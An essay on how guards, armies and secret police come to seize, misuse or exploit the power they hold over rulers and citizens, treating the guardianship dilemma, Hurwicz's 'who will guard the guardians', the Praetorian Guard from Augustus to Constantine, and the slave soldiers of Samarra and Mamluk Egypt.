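# Protective forces turned against those they were built to protect

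## What it means for a protective force to turn

A protective force is an armed body, agency or legal power that exists to keep a ruler, a constitution or a population safe. Examples include bodyguards, standing armies, secret police and emergency laws, and some of each have ended up ruling, robbing or attacking the people they were there to protect. The standard example is the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperor. In AD 193 some of its soldiers killed the emperor Pertinax after a reign of eighty-seven days. The senator Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History* (1927 translation) that the guard then took bids for the throne from two men, one inside its camp and one at the gate. The winner offered each soldier 25,000 sesterces.

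The person or body with lawful command of such a force is its controller, and the people whose safety is its stated purpose are the protected. With a bodyguard, the controller and the protected are the same person. The Roman emperor, for example, commanded the Praetorians who guarded him. With a modern army, they are different groups. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes how citizens delegate government to civilian leaders, who in turn delegate fighting to soldiers. The leaders are the controller, and the citizens are the protected, who do not command the troops directly.

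Capture means that a force has come to serve someone other than the people it was built to protect. Disobedience is a poor sign of capture, because soldiers who fire on a crowd of citizens may be following orders, and those who refuse may still be doing their job even though they have broken with their controller. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, a study of how autocrats organise repression, Greitens observes that citizens often die in large numbers in public places when militaries agree to repress, and that a military's refusal can bring down the dictator, after which either a democracy or another autocracy may follow.

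### Three routes to capture

In a seizure by the guard, the force removes or kills its controller, or dictates to him, as the Praetorians did in 193. In misuse by the controller, the force stays obedient and the controller turns it on the people it exists to protect, as the Chinese leadership did with its army around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In extraction, the force leaves its controller in place and uses its position to take money, posts or vetoes. The Praetorians profited this way under Commodus, Pertinax's predecessor, who gave them privileges that Cassius Dio calls a violation of precedent.

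One route can lead to another. Officers who seize a state become its controllers and may then misuse the troops they command. Greitens puts the yearly death toll at 1,280 under Argentina's military rulers and 18 under Brazil's.

A check on one route can make another easier, and obedience is the plainest example. A force that carried out every order would never stage a coup, but it would also arrest or shoot anyone its controller named. If officers can refuse orders, protection against misuse depends on the judgement of unelected armed men. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer (2025) describes the legal confusion in the United States when a senior commander resists an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that might violate the public's liberties. According to Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, the principal norm for democracies is that civilians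 have the right to be wrong, though he concedes that it strains military professionalism. The norm guards against seizure of power, but it also means that soldiers will sometimes carry out a wrong that civilians have chosen.

Generous pay and privileges give guards a reason to keep their patron alive, so a ruler may tolerate extraction to reduce the risk of guards seizing power. Pertinax stopped the soldiers' plundering, and Cassius Dio reports that they hated him bitterly for it.

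Rulers who fear a coup also protect themselves by splitting their security forces into rival services and recruiting from a narrow, favoured group. Greitens argues that this arrangement gives agents social and material incentives to escalate violence against civilians, and makes it harder for them to gather the intelligence needed to single out particular opponents. In her account, a single, broadly recruited service has reason to kill less but monitors the population more closely. By her count, East Germany's Stasi had one officer for every 166 inhabitants, while Saddam Hussein's Iraq, with its several competing services, had one for every 5,090. A low death toll under a service like the Stasi is therefore weak evidence that its controller was not misusing it.

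### The guardianship dilemma

These trade-offs reflect a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to threaten it. Machiavelli described a version of it in his warning to princes about mercenaries. He argued that an able captain will pursue his own greatness, so the prince cannot trust him, and an incapable one will ruin the prince anyway. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) takes this passage as its epigraph and describes two ways to resolve the problem. A government can build the force and accept the risk, or do without it and stay exposed to its other enemies. Costa Rica, which has no military, is one of the paper's extreme examples of the second option.

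Whether a force counts as having turned depends largely on how the test is worded. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) asked how to reconcile a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask with one subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. An army that massacres its own citizens on civilian orders passes both tests. It fails Feaver's 2025 restatement, under which the military must pose no threat to society or the state. He still looks to size and obedience to achieve this, however.

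Most practical remedies are meant to counter coups. Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to occur or succeed. One form is counterbalancing, which means keeping a second armed force outside the first one's command so that each can resist the other. A sunset is a legal provision that makes a force or power lapse on a fixed date unless someone with the authority to renew it does so. Rulers have also tried tight budgets, patronage, a professional culture that keeps officers out of politics, and appointing officers from the groups that benefit most from the existing order.

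McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the dilemma is as severe as it looks. A general who topples his ruler inherits the ruler's enemies, so a grave threat gives him a reason to stay loyal, provided both know how grave it is. The danger comes when the ruler thinks a threat is large and arms the general to meet it, but the general knows it is small. He then has the means for a coup and little to fear afterwards.

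This is a good argument about generals, but it leaves out the population. The model has two players, a ruler and a general, and it treats any threat from outside the government as external, even a domestic one. A general who crushes a popular uprising therefore counts as a loyal general who has dealt with an external threat, so the ruler's dilemma can be solved while the citizens' problem gets worse.

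### Guards for the guards

The obvious remedy for a dangerous guard is to have someone watch him, but then someone must watch the watcher. The oldest discussion of this problem, in Plato's *Republic*, seems at first to dismiss it. In this dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates designs an ideal city and forbids its guardians to get drunk. His companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

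Later in the same book Socrates is much more worried about this. He imagines shepherds who rear their dogs so badly that hunger or indiscipline makes them attack the sheep like wolves, and he asks how the city can stop its own armed helpers from becoming savage masters. Examiners must test the candidates from childhood with pain, fear and pleasure. He considers education the chief safeguard, though he does not affirm that the education he has just described is the right one. The guards may own only what is indispensable and may not keep a house or storeroom that others cannot enter. They eat together, receive a stipend that leaves neither surplus nor shortage at the end of the year, and may not touch gold or silver. He warns that guards who acquire land and money will become the "enemies and masters" of their fellow citizens and will fear them more than any foreign army.

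These rules mainly concern extraction. Plato keeps the guards poor so that they will not prey on the city. Later rulers who feared coups tended to do the opposite, choosing officers who profited from the existing order and so had less reason to overthrow it. Aristotle objected that Plato's city would split into two hostile camps. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, answers that the objection assumes the guards' education and enforced disinterestedness will fail. That is fair, but if they do fail, the city has few other safeguards, because the same trained class supplies its rulers and its soldiers.

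The famous question *quis custodiet ipsos custodes* comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long tirade against Roman wives written in the early second century AD. Old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors, and the poet asks who will guard the guards, since a wily wife begins with them. A second version of the lines adds that she rewards them with sex and that they keep quiet because they took part. The danger is that the wife will bribe her guards, which is closest to extraction, and that her husband will never find out. Nobody in the poem fears that the guards will take over the house.

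The economist Leonid Hurwicz titled his Nobel Prize lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He contrasted Juvenal's cynicism with Glaucon's trust, but by quoting only the exchange about drunkenness, he made Plato seem more trusting than the whole dialogue supports. He then explained that if the first level of guards needs a second to guard it, the second needs a third, and so on, but no society has infinitely many guards.

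Hurwicz worked in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Rules define each player's legal moves, but players can also cheat, and he called the game that includes the illegal moves the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive in the true game than keeping them. Hurwicz thought it too strict to require this for every player whatever the others do, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. Soldiers in a mutiny are in that position. Cassius Dio writes that the men who came for Pertinax at first sheathed their swords in embarrassment, until one of them struck and the rest joined in.

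Hurwicz avoided the regress by arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are enough if being watched keeps a guard honest. Elections create a similar circle. Officials enforce the law on behalf of citizens, elected supervisors oversee the officials, and citizens can vote out supervisors who tolerate corruption.

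Personal ambition may check corruption where nobody votes. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. He also believed in "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. A few rules need no human guard. For example, a device at a car park's unauthorised exit slashes the tyres of any car that leaves that way.

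Hurwicz claimed only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and he gave Prohibition as an example of a law that the authorities never effectively enforced. His argument depends mostly on his proviso about watching. In the bribery case, several tiers of supervisors were already taking a cut, so the extra tiers only spread the money among more people. Three guards watching one another in a circle can also agree to share bribes. If the guards are armed, a watcher who sees a coup coming must also be able to stop it, so the members of the circle need enough force to resist one another. This is counterbalancing, which may bring the harm to civilians that Greitens describes.

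Voters can control their guards only while the guards leave the voting alone. In 193, the Roman senate confirmed as emperor the man who had bought the throne. According to Cassius Dio, heavily armed troops surrounded the building during the session, and more soldiers were inside the chamber.

### Famous betrayals and quiet guards

Histories record guards that killed emperors but mostly omit those that served for decades and retired. The well-known cases are therefore much better evidence of how capture happens than of how often it happens.

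Estimates of how often protective forces turn on leaders depend on which cases are counted. McMahon and Slantchev report that coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. They also report 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, which come to nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader in that period. The first figure makes the army look like a dictator's chief danger, even though the second makes coups look like an uncommon way to lose office. Both figures cover only leaders who fell, so measuring how often guards betray the people they guard would also require counting the years in which a force could have struck but did not.

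Research on repression has a similar gap. The common picture of dictatorship comes mostly from a few regimes, above all Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia, which Greitens warns may be outliers. She adds that much of the research looks at protests that reached the street, and so overlooks places where the security services successfully deterred or pre-empted opposition.

The record therefore omits some forces that turned, as well as loyal guards. A coup can be dated and recorded, but an officer corps that lives off the state budget for a generation, or a secret police so thorough that nobody protests, may never produce an event that anyone could enter in a dataset. The record probably makes seizure look too common relative to misuse and extraction, whether it overstates or understates the overall rate of turning.

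Witnesses have their own biases. Cassius Dio owed his praetorship, a senior magistracy, to Pertinax, and as an advocate he had often proved Didius Julianus, the winning bidder, guilty of offences. He admits he feared both Julianus and the soldiers. He saw the troops at the senate that evening, but he learned only second-hand what had happened at the camp.

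## The Praetorian Guard, 27 BC to AD 312

The Praetorian Guard grew out of the escorts that generals kept during the civil wars of the late Roman Republic. Augustus won the last of those wars, became the first emperor in 27 BC and made his own escort a permanent force. Guy de la Bédoyère, in *The Praetorian Guard*, thinks that it may have had nine cohorts, or units, of 500 men under Augustus, and that it had ten of 1,000 in the early third century. The guard had no end date, unlike the Republic's dictatorship, an emergency office that expired after six months. Guardsmen earned more than legionaries, the ordinary soldiers on the frontiers, and served fewer years. As de la Bédoyère points out, they would lose their jobs and status without an emperor. They therefore had a stronger reason to protect the office than to protect whoever held it.

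### Augustus's precautions and how they lapsed

Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus* that Augustus never allowed more than three cohorts of the guard in Rome, gave them no permanent camp, and quartered the rest in nearby towns. De la Bédoyère thinks Augustus did this to hide how much he depended on the guard. Dispersing the guard also meant that no officer could bring all of it to the palace in an afternoon.

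In 2 BC Augustus also divided the command by appointing two prefects, Quintus Ostorius Scapula and Publius Salvius Aper, to lead the guard together. Both were equestrians, members of the wealthy class below the senators, and at the time an equestrian could hardly claim the throne. No prefect became emperor until Macrinus in 217.

Augustus kept a separate personal bodyguard of Germans, who had no families or patrons in Roman politics. He dismissed them after German tribes destroyed the army of his general Varus in AD 9.

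Augustus's last precaution was financial. Suetonius reports that he fixed every soldier's pay, length of service and discharge reward so that neither age nor poverty would tempt veterans into revolution, and that he set up a military treasury with its own taxes to fund this. A guardsman received 20,000 sesterces after sixteen years, so a soldier's best way to get a large sum was to finish his service quietly.

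Most of these arrangements ended within a decade of Augustus's death in AD 14. The German bodyguard returned, but the divided command ended under the next emperor, Tiberius, when the equestrian Sejanus, who had shared the prefecture with his father, came to hold it alone. By AD 23 he had gathered the scattered cohorts into one camp on the edge of Rome.

In *The Annals*, written early in the second century, Tacitus lists Sejanus's stated reasons for the camp: dispersed soldiers lost discipline, a single force could respond faster to an emergency, and a camp would keep the men away from the temptations of the city. Tacitus calls these pretexts. In his view, Sejanus wanted all the cohorts to receive orders at the same moment, and wanted the sight of their numbers to embolden them and frighten the citizens. The two lists are compatible, because a guard that can assemble quickly to stop an assassin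 can also be used against the senate. Tiberius could therefore have approved the camp for sound reasons and still have made a mistake.

Sejanus then learned the soldiers' names and chose their centurions and tribunes, which gave him patronage that should have belonged to the emperor. Tiberius's son Drusus complained that the prefect now controlled the soldiers. Drusus died that year, and Tacitus believed that Sejanus had poisoned him.

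In 31 Tiberius moved against Sejanus by secretly giving his command to another officer, Macro. Macro sent the guardsmen on duty at the senate back to their camp while the night watch, Rome's firemen and police, surrounded the building. The senate had Sejanus executed the same day. Counterbalancing worked here because Tiberius had a second force in the city and could surprise the guard's commander. Afterward he paid each guardsman 4,000 sesterces for not siding with Sejanus, and he left the guard in its camp.

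Tiberius understood that money could transfer the guards' loyalty. When the senator Junius Gallio proposed a theatre privilege for guardsmen who had completed their service, Tiberius rebuked him and, according to Tacitus, asked what business Gallio had with soldiers who should receive orders and rewards only from the emperor. That rule could not secure the guards' loyalty when there was no emperor.

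### The seizures, from Caligula to Balbinus

In January 41, Cassius Chaerea and other officers of the guard killed Caligula, Tiberius's successor. They acted from personal grievance and hatred of his rule. Some senators hoped to restore the Republic, but the ordinary guardsmen did not want one. Guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding behind a curtain in the palace, took him to their camp and declared him emperor. He promised them 15,000 sesterces each.

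Neither of the other forces in Rome prevented this. The German bodyguard arrived too late to save Caligula and killed several people in revenge, including bystanders. The city cohorts, a separate police force, briefly supported the senate and then went over to Claudius, who executed Chaerea and ruled for thirteen years. De la Bédoyère allows that Claudius may have known about the plot, and notes that his coins showed him and the guard welcoming each other.

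In 68 the prefect Nymphidius Sabinus persuaded the guard to abandon Nero by promising each man 30,000 sesterces in the name of Galba, a governor in Spain who had rebelled. Galba became emperor and refused to pay, saying that he was used to levying soldiers, not buying them. He also disbanded the emperor's German bodyguard. On 15 January 69 a small party of guardsmen hailed his rival Otho, who had been handing them money, as emperor, and soldiers killed Galba in the Forum.

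Otho lasted three months before the Rhine legions of another claimant, Vitellius, defeated him. Vitellius secured a loyal guard by replacing Otho's guardsmen with his own legionaries. Many of the dismissed men, trained soldiers with a grudge, joined the army of Vespasian, which captured Rome that December.

In 97 the Praetorian prefect Casperius Aelianus and his guardsmen besieged the elderly emperor Nerva in his palace. They demanded that he hand over the killers of his predecessor, Domitian, who had been popular with the soldiers. Nerva gave way, and the guardsmen killed them. Nerva then adopted Trajan, who commanded an army on the Rhine, as his heir. Trajan summoned Aelianus and had him killed.

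De la Bédoyère writes that we hear almost nothing of the guard between 96 and 180, and he attributes this to the emperors' personal standing. The humiliation of Nerva, which falls within those years, suggests a further reason for the quiet that followed. Trajan already commanded legions before he entered Rome as emperor, and the guard had just seen him punish the prefect who coerced Nerva.

By 193 the guard had grown used to the indulgence of Commodus, and his successor, Pertinax, offended it almost at once. Cassius Dio says that Pertinax's first speech in the camp would have gone well if he had not ended by promising to put right many distressing things, which the soldiers took to mean their privileges. Herodian's third-century *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation) adds that Pertinax forbade guardsmen to carry axes in the street or strike people they met. The prefect Laetus had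 helped to put Pertinax on the throne but did not get what he wanted in return. He executed soldiers, pretending to act on the emperor's orders, and the rest feared that they would be next.

Only about 200 men stormed the palace. Pertinax had cavalry and the night watch at hand, and Dio thinks he could probably have killed his attackers, but he went out to reason with them instead. None of the other guardsmen barred the way, and the palace servants opened the doors. After the attackers murdered Pertinax, Didius Julianus bought the throne. When a crowd rejected his offer of money the next day, he ordered the killing of those standing nearest. The guard's own men had seized control of it, and about a day later a new emperor was misusing it.

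In 238 the senate chose two of its members, Pupienus and Balbinus, to rule together against the emperor Maximinus. After Maximinus was killed by his own troops, Pupienus returned to Rome with a force of German soldiers loyal to him, whom he intended as a counterweight to the guard. The guardsmen resented emperors they had not chosen, and they feared that the Germans would replace them. They attacked the palace when most people were at the games. Pupienus wanted to call in the Germans, but Balbinus suspected that his colleague meant to use them against him. While the two argued, the guardsmen seized them, dragged them through the city and killed them, then proclaimed the thirteen-year-old Gordian III emperor.

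### The donative

A donative was a cash gift from the emperor to his soldiers, and the largest usually came at his accession. A guardsman could also expect a bequest in the old emperor's will. Accession donatives and bequests both depended on a change of emperor, so the guard could earn more when emperors changed more often. Augustus's discharge reward, by contrast, went to men who served out their time under any emperor.

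Modern estimates, projected from earlier pay scales, put a guardsman's pay in 193 at around 4,000 sesterces a year, though no ancient writer gives a figure. At that rate, the 25,000 that Julianus promised each man was more than six years' pay. It also exceeded the 20,000 that Augustus had set as the reward for a whole career. Pertinax had already given each man 12,000. The promises made at the beginning and end of his eighty-seven-day reign totalled 37,000 sesterces per man, compared with roughly 950 in wages over the same period.

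The incentive depends on how long reigns last. If annual pay is *w*, the donative is *D* and an average reign lasts *T* years, a guardsman's average yearly income is *w* + *D*/*T*. With pay of 4,000 and a donative of 25,000, he averages 5,250 a year when reigns last twenty years and 9,000 when they last five, with more than half of the 9,000 coming from the donative.

A guardsman who helped to kill his emperor also put his job at risk. Halfway through a sixteen-year term he could still expect 32,000 sesterces in wages and 20,000 on discharge, so dismissal would cost him 52,000. A new donative of 25,000 would outweigh that risk only if he thought the chance of dismissal was below 25,000/52,000, or about 48 per cent. This calculation leaves out the risk of execution, which made murder less attractive, and the chance of plunder, which made it more so. It also ignores the donative he might have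 received anyway when the emperor died naturally. Still, it shows why guards could have more to gain from keeping an emperor alive if there was a credible threat that an outsider would avenge him.

Only the 200 guardsmen who entered the palace faced the danger, but every man in the camp stood to receive the same sum. Those who stayed in their quarters therefore had no financial reason to stop the others.

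A large donative did not always lead to violence. According to Dio, Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor Lucius Verus gave about 20,000 sesterces a man at their accession in 161, and Marcus ruled until he died in 180. They had inherited 2,700 million sesterces, whereas Pertinax found one million in the treasury. He sold Commodus's statues, horses and furniture to raise 12,000 a man, then claimed in the senate that he had given as much as Marcus and Lucius. The soldiers present knew this was false and muttered angrily.

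Poorer emperors therefore had to match the generosity of their predecessors. Julianus's promise would have cost about 112 million sesterces for a guard of 4,500, or 250 million for one of 10,000. Herodian says Julianus did not have the money and the guard felt cheated. In the *Scriptores Historia Augusta, Didius Julianus*, a life from a late Roman collection of imperial biographies, he instead promises 25,000 a man and pays 30,000.

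### Was there an auction?

Dio and Herodian both lived through these years, but their accounts of the sale differ. In Dio's account, it took place on the day of the murder, and the bidder inside the camp was Sulpicianus, Pertinax's father-in-law and the prefect of the city, whom Pertinax had sent to calm the soldiers. The offers had reached 20,000 sesterces when Julianus, at the gate, added 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers.

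Herodian puts the sale after a day or two of quiet. The guardsmen shut themselves in because they were afraid of the people. When nobody came to avenge Pertinax, they sent the men with the loudest voices up on the wall to announce that the empire was for sale. Julianus heard of it at a drinking party, and his wife, daughter and hangers-on urged him to go. Sulpicianus arrived at about the same time, but the soldiers refused to admit him. They would not open the gates until they knew what Julianus would pay, so they let him in by a ladder. Herodian does not say how much he offered.

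Dio and Herodian contradict each other on the timing, where Sulpicianus was and who opened the sale. Dio reports no announcement and uses an auction only as a comparison for what two ambitious men and a willing garrison did. The wall, the criers and the public offer come from Herodian. Both accounts describe two candidates at the camp, promises of money, and a fear that Sulpicianus would avenge his son-in-law. In the *Historia Augusta* life, Julianus also warns the soldiers against choosing an avenger.

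Because of that fear, Julianus could offer the murderers protection from prosecution as well as cash. Herodian adds that he promised to restore Commodus's honours and the powers that the guard had held under Commodus. Sulpicianus might have had to offer far more than Julianus to make up for being Pertinax's relative, whereas a plain auction would have gone to the highest bidder.

Most modern historians accept the sale, though in the nineteenth century Barthold Niebuhr could not believe that the two men had bid against each other as if at an auction. De la Bédoyère retells the bidding as fact, and *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire* (Johns 2026) also describes two rivals raising their offers. The guard probably did bargain with competing candidates and take the better offer, but the formal proclamation from the wall is doubtful. Dio had reason to make Julianus look contemptible,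 but Herodian disagrees with Dio on so many details, which suggests that Herodian was not simply copying him.

Several later writers accuse Julianus of plotting the murder as well. Dickinson College Commentaries blames the prefect Laetus and dismisses the charge against Julianus because neither Dio nor Herodian mentions it. One of the accusers, the fourth-century historian Eutropius, also says Julianus ruled for seven months, although he ruled for only sixty-six days.

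### Counting dead emperors

Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer who works on risk, looked for patterns across 69 Roman rulers, from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. His university, Georgia Tech (2020), reports that 62 per cent of them died violently, a count that includes suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies. Saleh took his dates from an online encyclopaedia of emperors and treated the time from accession to violent death as engineers treat the time until a machine part fails.

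The quantity of interest in this method is the hazard, the risk of a violent death at a given point for an emperor who has survived that long. Courthouse News summarises Saleh's finding that the risk was greatest in the first year and fell over the next seven. It later rose again. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, restate his fitted curve, in which *S*(*t*) is the share of emperors who have escaped violent death after *t* years:

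*S*(*t*) = 0.876 exp[−(*t*/12.835)^0.618] + 0.124 exp[−(*t*/14.833)^13.387]

The exponent in the first term, 0.618, is below one, so the risk falls over time. The large exponent in the second term produces a cluster of deaths at around fifteen years. On this curve, an emperor had about a 16 per cent chance of dying violently in his first year. If he survived that year, the chance was about 9 per cent in his second, 4 or 5 per cent in his eighth and 14 per cent in his fifteenth.

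Ramos and colleagues object that the curve eventually falls to zero, which implies that every emperor would die violently if he ruled long enough. In their alternative model, a quarter of emperors would never die violently. Using Saleh's data, they also find that the risk falls, then rises suddenly at thirteen years. The later rise is less certain than the fall in both models, because Saleh's second term carries 12.4 per cent of the weight, equivalent to about nine reigns, and Ramos and colleagues chose their turning point by searching for the best fit.

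The evidence that emperors faced more danger early in their reigns is stronger, but it does not show that they became safer as they gained experience. Suppose that half of all emperors were weak usurpers with a constant high risk and half were secure heirs with a constant low risk. The usurpers would tend to die first, so the average risk among the survivors would fall even though no emperor had become safer. Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited the throne tended to rule longer, which fits this explanation.

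Saleh concluded that the main cause was the motives and ambitions of the people involved, not the legions or the system of government. His data cannot settle this because they show only when emperors died and whether they died violently. A curve fitted to those dates includes no measure of ambition or institutions, and it cannot separate killings by the guard from other violent deaths.

Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, test whether low rainfall contributed to the assassination of emperors. Troops on the northern frontier depended on local food, and the paper argues that dry years left them hungry, which led to mutinies that weakened the emperor enough to invite assassination. Christian matched rainfall estimates from thousands of tree rings in France and Germany with records of mutinies and assassinations, according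 to Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated*.

The study, which covers 27 BC to AD 476, finds that a fall of one standard deviation in rainfall raises the probability of an assassination by 11.6 per cent of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely values usually vary.) Low rainfall also predicts frontier mutinies. The relationship with assassinations lost its statistical significance in a check that replaced the previous year's rainfall with the following year's, which cannot have caused an assassination.

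The effect is modest and clearest in the third century, which was both dry and full of civil wars, so a few bad decades may account for much of it. The separate links from rain to mutiny and from rain to murder also do not prove that the mutinies caused the murders. The proposed chain begins with the legions, not the guard in Rome. If this is right, the soldiers who could rescue an emperor from his guards were also a danger to him.

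### The legions as an outside check

Rome's strongest forces were far from the capital. Tacitus lists twenty-five legions for AD 23, eight of them on the Rhine, compared with nine praetorian and three city cohorts in Rome. He notes that the two legions in Dalmatia, across the Adriatic, were close enough to call on if Italy suddenly needed help. The guard could always act before the legions did, but it could not win a war against a frontier army.

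Dio writes that in 193, after Julianus's troops had killed and wounded protesters in Rome, the crowd seized weapons, occupied the Circus for a night and a day without food, and called on the soldiers in the provinces for help, especially those of Pescennius Niger in Syria. Three governors, each with three legions, bid for power. Niger delayed in Antioch, while Septimius Severus, in Pannonia on the Danube, told his men that he wanted only to avenge Pertinax and marched at once.

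Julianus emptied the public and temple treasuries to buy back the guard's goodwill, according to Herodian, but his men were reluctant to fight the Danube army. Severus promised them safety if they handed over the killers of Pertinax, and they did. Livius' *Didius Julianus (2)* dates the senate's transfer of power to Severus to 1 June, Julianus's death to the next day, and Severus's entry into Rome to 9 June, seventy-three days after the murder of Pertinax.

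Before entering Rome, Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade without their armour, and his own soldiers surrounded them. According to an editor's introduction to Herodian, in *History of the Emperors*, Severus executed the ringleaders and banished the rest from Italy. In de la Bédoyère's account, he told the guardsmen that they deserved to die a thousand times, made them strip, and forbade them to come within a hundred miles of Rome.

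This was an effective punishment but did much less to restore lawful government, because Severus had no better legal claim than Julianus until his army was close enough to persuade the senate. His wars against Niger and then Albinus, the governor of Britain, lasted until 197. An outside army could remove a captured guard, but the army's commander then took control, and other commanders could try to do the same.

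Severus filled the new guard from his own legions. Tacitus says the old guard had come mostly from central Italy and the older Roman colonies. The new men owed their promotion to Severus, and they did not overthrow him. But they still lived in Sejanus's camp, stood closest to the emperor and expected money from his successor. Severus also stationed a legion at Albanum, a short march from Rome, where it could counterbalance the guard.

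Severus's sons inherited his guard but not necessarily its loyalty. In 217 the prefect Macrinus had Severus's son Caracalla murdered and took the throne. The Albanum legion, then on campaign in the east, helped to overthrow Macrinus the following year. In 222 the guard killed the emperor Elagabalus and replaced him with his cousin. De la Bédoyère judges Severus's guard no better than the one it replaced. Severus's purge may even have made later guards more dangerous to emperors who seemed likely to copy it, since the men who killed Pupienus and Balbinus feared being purged in the same way.

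The guard helped make Maxentius emperor in 306, when the government was threatening to abolish what remained of the force, and fought for him when Constantine invaded Italy. Constantine defeated Maxentius at the Milvian Bridge outside Rome in 312, then permanently disbanded the guard and dismantled its camp. The post of praetorian prefect survived as a civilian administrative office.

New mounted units called the *scholae palatinae* took over protecting the emperor and answered directly to him. They behaved better in that they never offered the throne for sale, and the coups of the fourth century came mainly from the field armies. In 350, for example, the officer Magnentius used two elite legions to overthrow Constantine's son Constans. The improvement was only partly due to the new design. Emperors now spent much of their time travelling with large armies, so their bodyguards were rarely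 the only strong force nearby.

After emperors settled in Constantinople, the *scholae* became largely ceremonial by the later fifth century, and the emperor Leo I raised a smaller fighting guard, the Excubitors. Their commander, Justin, became emperor in 518. Reportedly, a court official had given him money to buy the soldiers' support for another candidate, and he used it to buy their support for himself.

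## Slave soldiers and the Janissaries, 833 to 1826

The Praetorians came mostly from Italy, and they could sell the throne because ambitious men in Rome wanted to buy it. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers tried to keep their guards out of local politics by recruiting them from far away. A boy from the Central Asian steppe had no family, land or faction in the country he guarded, so in theory he would depend entirely on the ruler who bought, trained and promoted him. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, literally means "one owned".

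The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, adopted slave soldiers on a large scale. According to Petry, in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, they could no longer count on the Arab tribesmen who had served earlier caliphs, because the descendants of the Arab conquerors had largely merged with the local population. The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who came to the throne in 833, recruited thousands of Turks and in 836 moved them, with his court, from Baghdad to a new capital at Samarra. The geographer al-Ya'qubi reports that al-Mu'tasim bought slave women for the Turks to marry and forbade them to marry local people.

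Historians disagree about how many of these men were slaves. Matthew Gordon, who wrote a history of the Turkish troops at Samarra, notes that Étienne de la Vaissière has challenged his account of their origins and enslaved status. If some of them were free men from leading Central Asian families, they probably brought their own followers and depended less on the caliph than slave soldiers were meant to.

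### The killings at Samarra, 861 to 870

In December 861 Turkish officers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil, al-Mu'tasim's son, during a night of drinking. He had recently ordered the seizure of estates belonging to Wasif, one of their commanders. Al-Mutawakkil's heir died six months later, perhaps of poison.

The historian al-Tabari, in *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* (1985 translation), describes how the officers chose the next caliph. They made the other commanders swear to accept whomever Bugha the Elder, Bugha the Younger and Utamish picked. They ruled out al-Mutawakkil's sons, who might avenge their father. They settled on al-Musta'in because they were still loyal to al-Mu'tasim, who had recruited them and had died twenty years earlier, and wanted to keep the caliphate among his descendants.

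In another account of the meeting, Bugha the Elder wanted a caliph whom the officers would fear and respect. He said that if they chose one who feared them, they would compete among themselves and kill one another. The others persuaded him otherwise, and he died of an illness that summer. By the end of 868, Utamish, Wasif and Bugha the Younger had all died violently.

The townspeople had no say in the choice of caliph, and some of them fought it. As the new caliph, al-Musta'in, went to his first public audience, about fifty horsemen and a crowd from the markets charged the troops lining his route, shouting for al-Mu'tazz, one of al-Mutawakkil's sons. Bath attendants and sellers of barley juice looted the armoury and killed Turks in the streets. The authorities then withheld military pay from anyone who had not sworn allegiance to al-Musta'in.

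A poet compared the caliph al-Musta'in to a parrot in a cage between Wasif and Bugha, repeating what they told him. Al-Musta'in fled to Baghdad in 865 and lost a civil war to al-Mu'tazz, whose side killed him. George Saliba, who translated al-Tabari, notes that a year of government now cost as much as two years of tax from the whole realm. In 869 al-Mu'tazz could not pay the troops, who overthrew him and left him to die. They killed his successor, al-Muhtadi, in 870. Four caliphs had died violently in nine years, or five if al-Mutawakkil's heir was poisoned.

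The killings stopped under the next caliph, al-Mu'tamid, whose brother al-Muwaffaq took command of the army. The Turks now had a leader from the dynasty who could pay them and win wars. This kept the caliph alive, but al-Muwaffaq held most of the power.

Petry thinks isolation caused much of the trouble. Training made the recruits competitive, and separation led them to despise civilians and fear them as a hostile majority. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste, entitled to an outsized share of the state's money in return for protecting it. Isolation also made dismissal more frightening. A local soldier who lost his post could go home to his family, but a slave soldier could lose everything he had. His dependence made him loyal only as long as he thought the ruler meant to keep him.

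### From bodyguard to government in Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin and sultan of Egypt from 1240, faced quarrels within his family and ethnic tensions in his army. Petry writes that al-Salih imported more than a thousand Turkish slave soldiers, or mamluks, as a personal bodyguard and housed them in a garrison on the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded, and al-Salih died during the campaign. His mamluks defeated the French and captured their king.

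Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived from northern Mesopotamia with his own trusted men and made it clear that they would replace his father's officers, who had just saved Egypt. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250.

They had no plan for what came next. One group of mamluks supported al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had given them valuable grants of land. Their rivals insisted on a member of the dynasty, so when an officer named Aybak became sultan, he had to marry Shajar al-Durr and share the title with a young prince. Aybak was murdered in 1257, and rumour blamed his wife, who was herself murdered within a week. Another officer, Qutuz, ruled through Aybak's adolescent son and deposed him when the Mongols threatened to invade.

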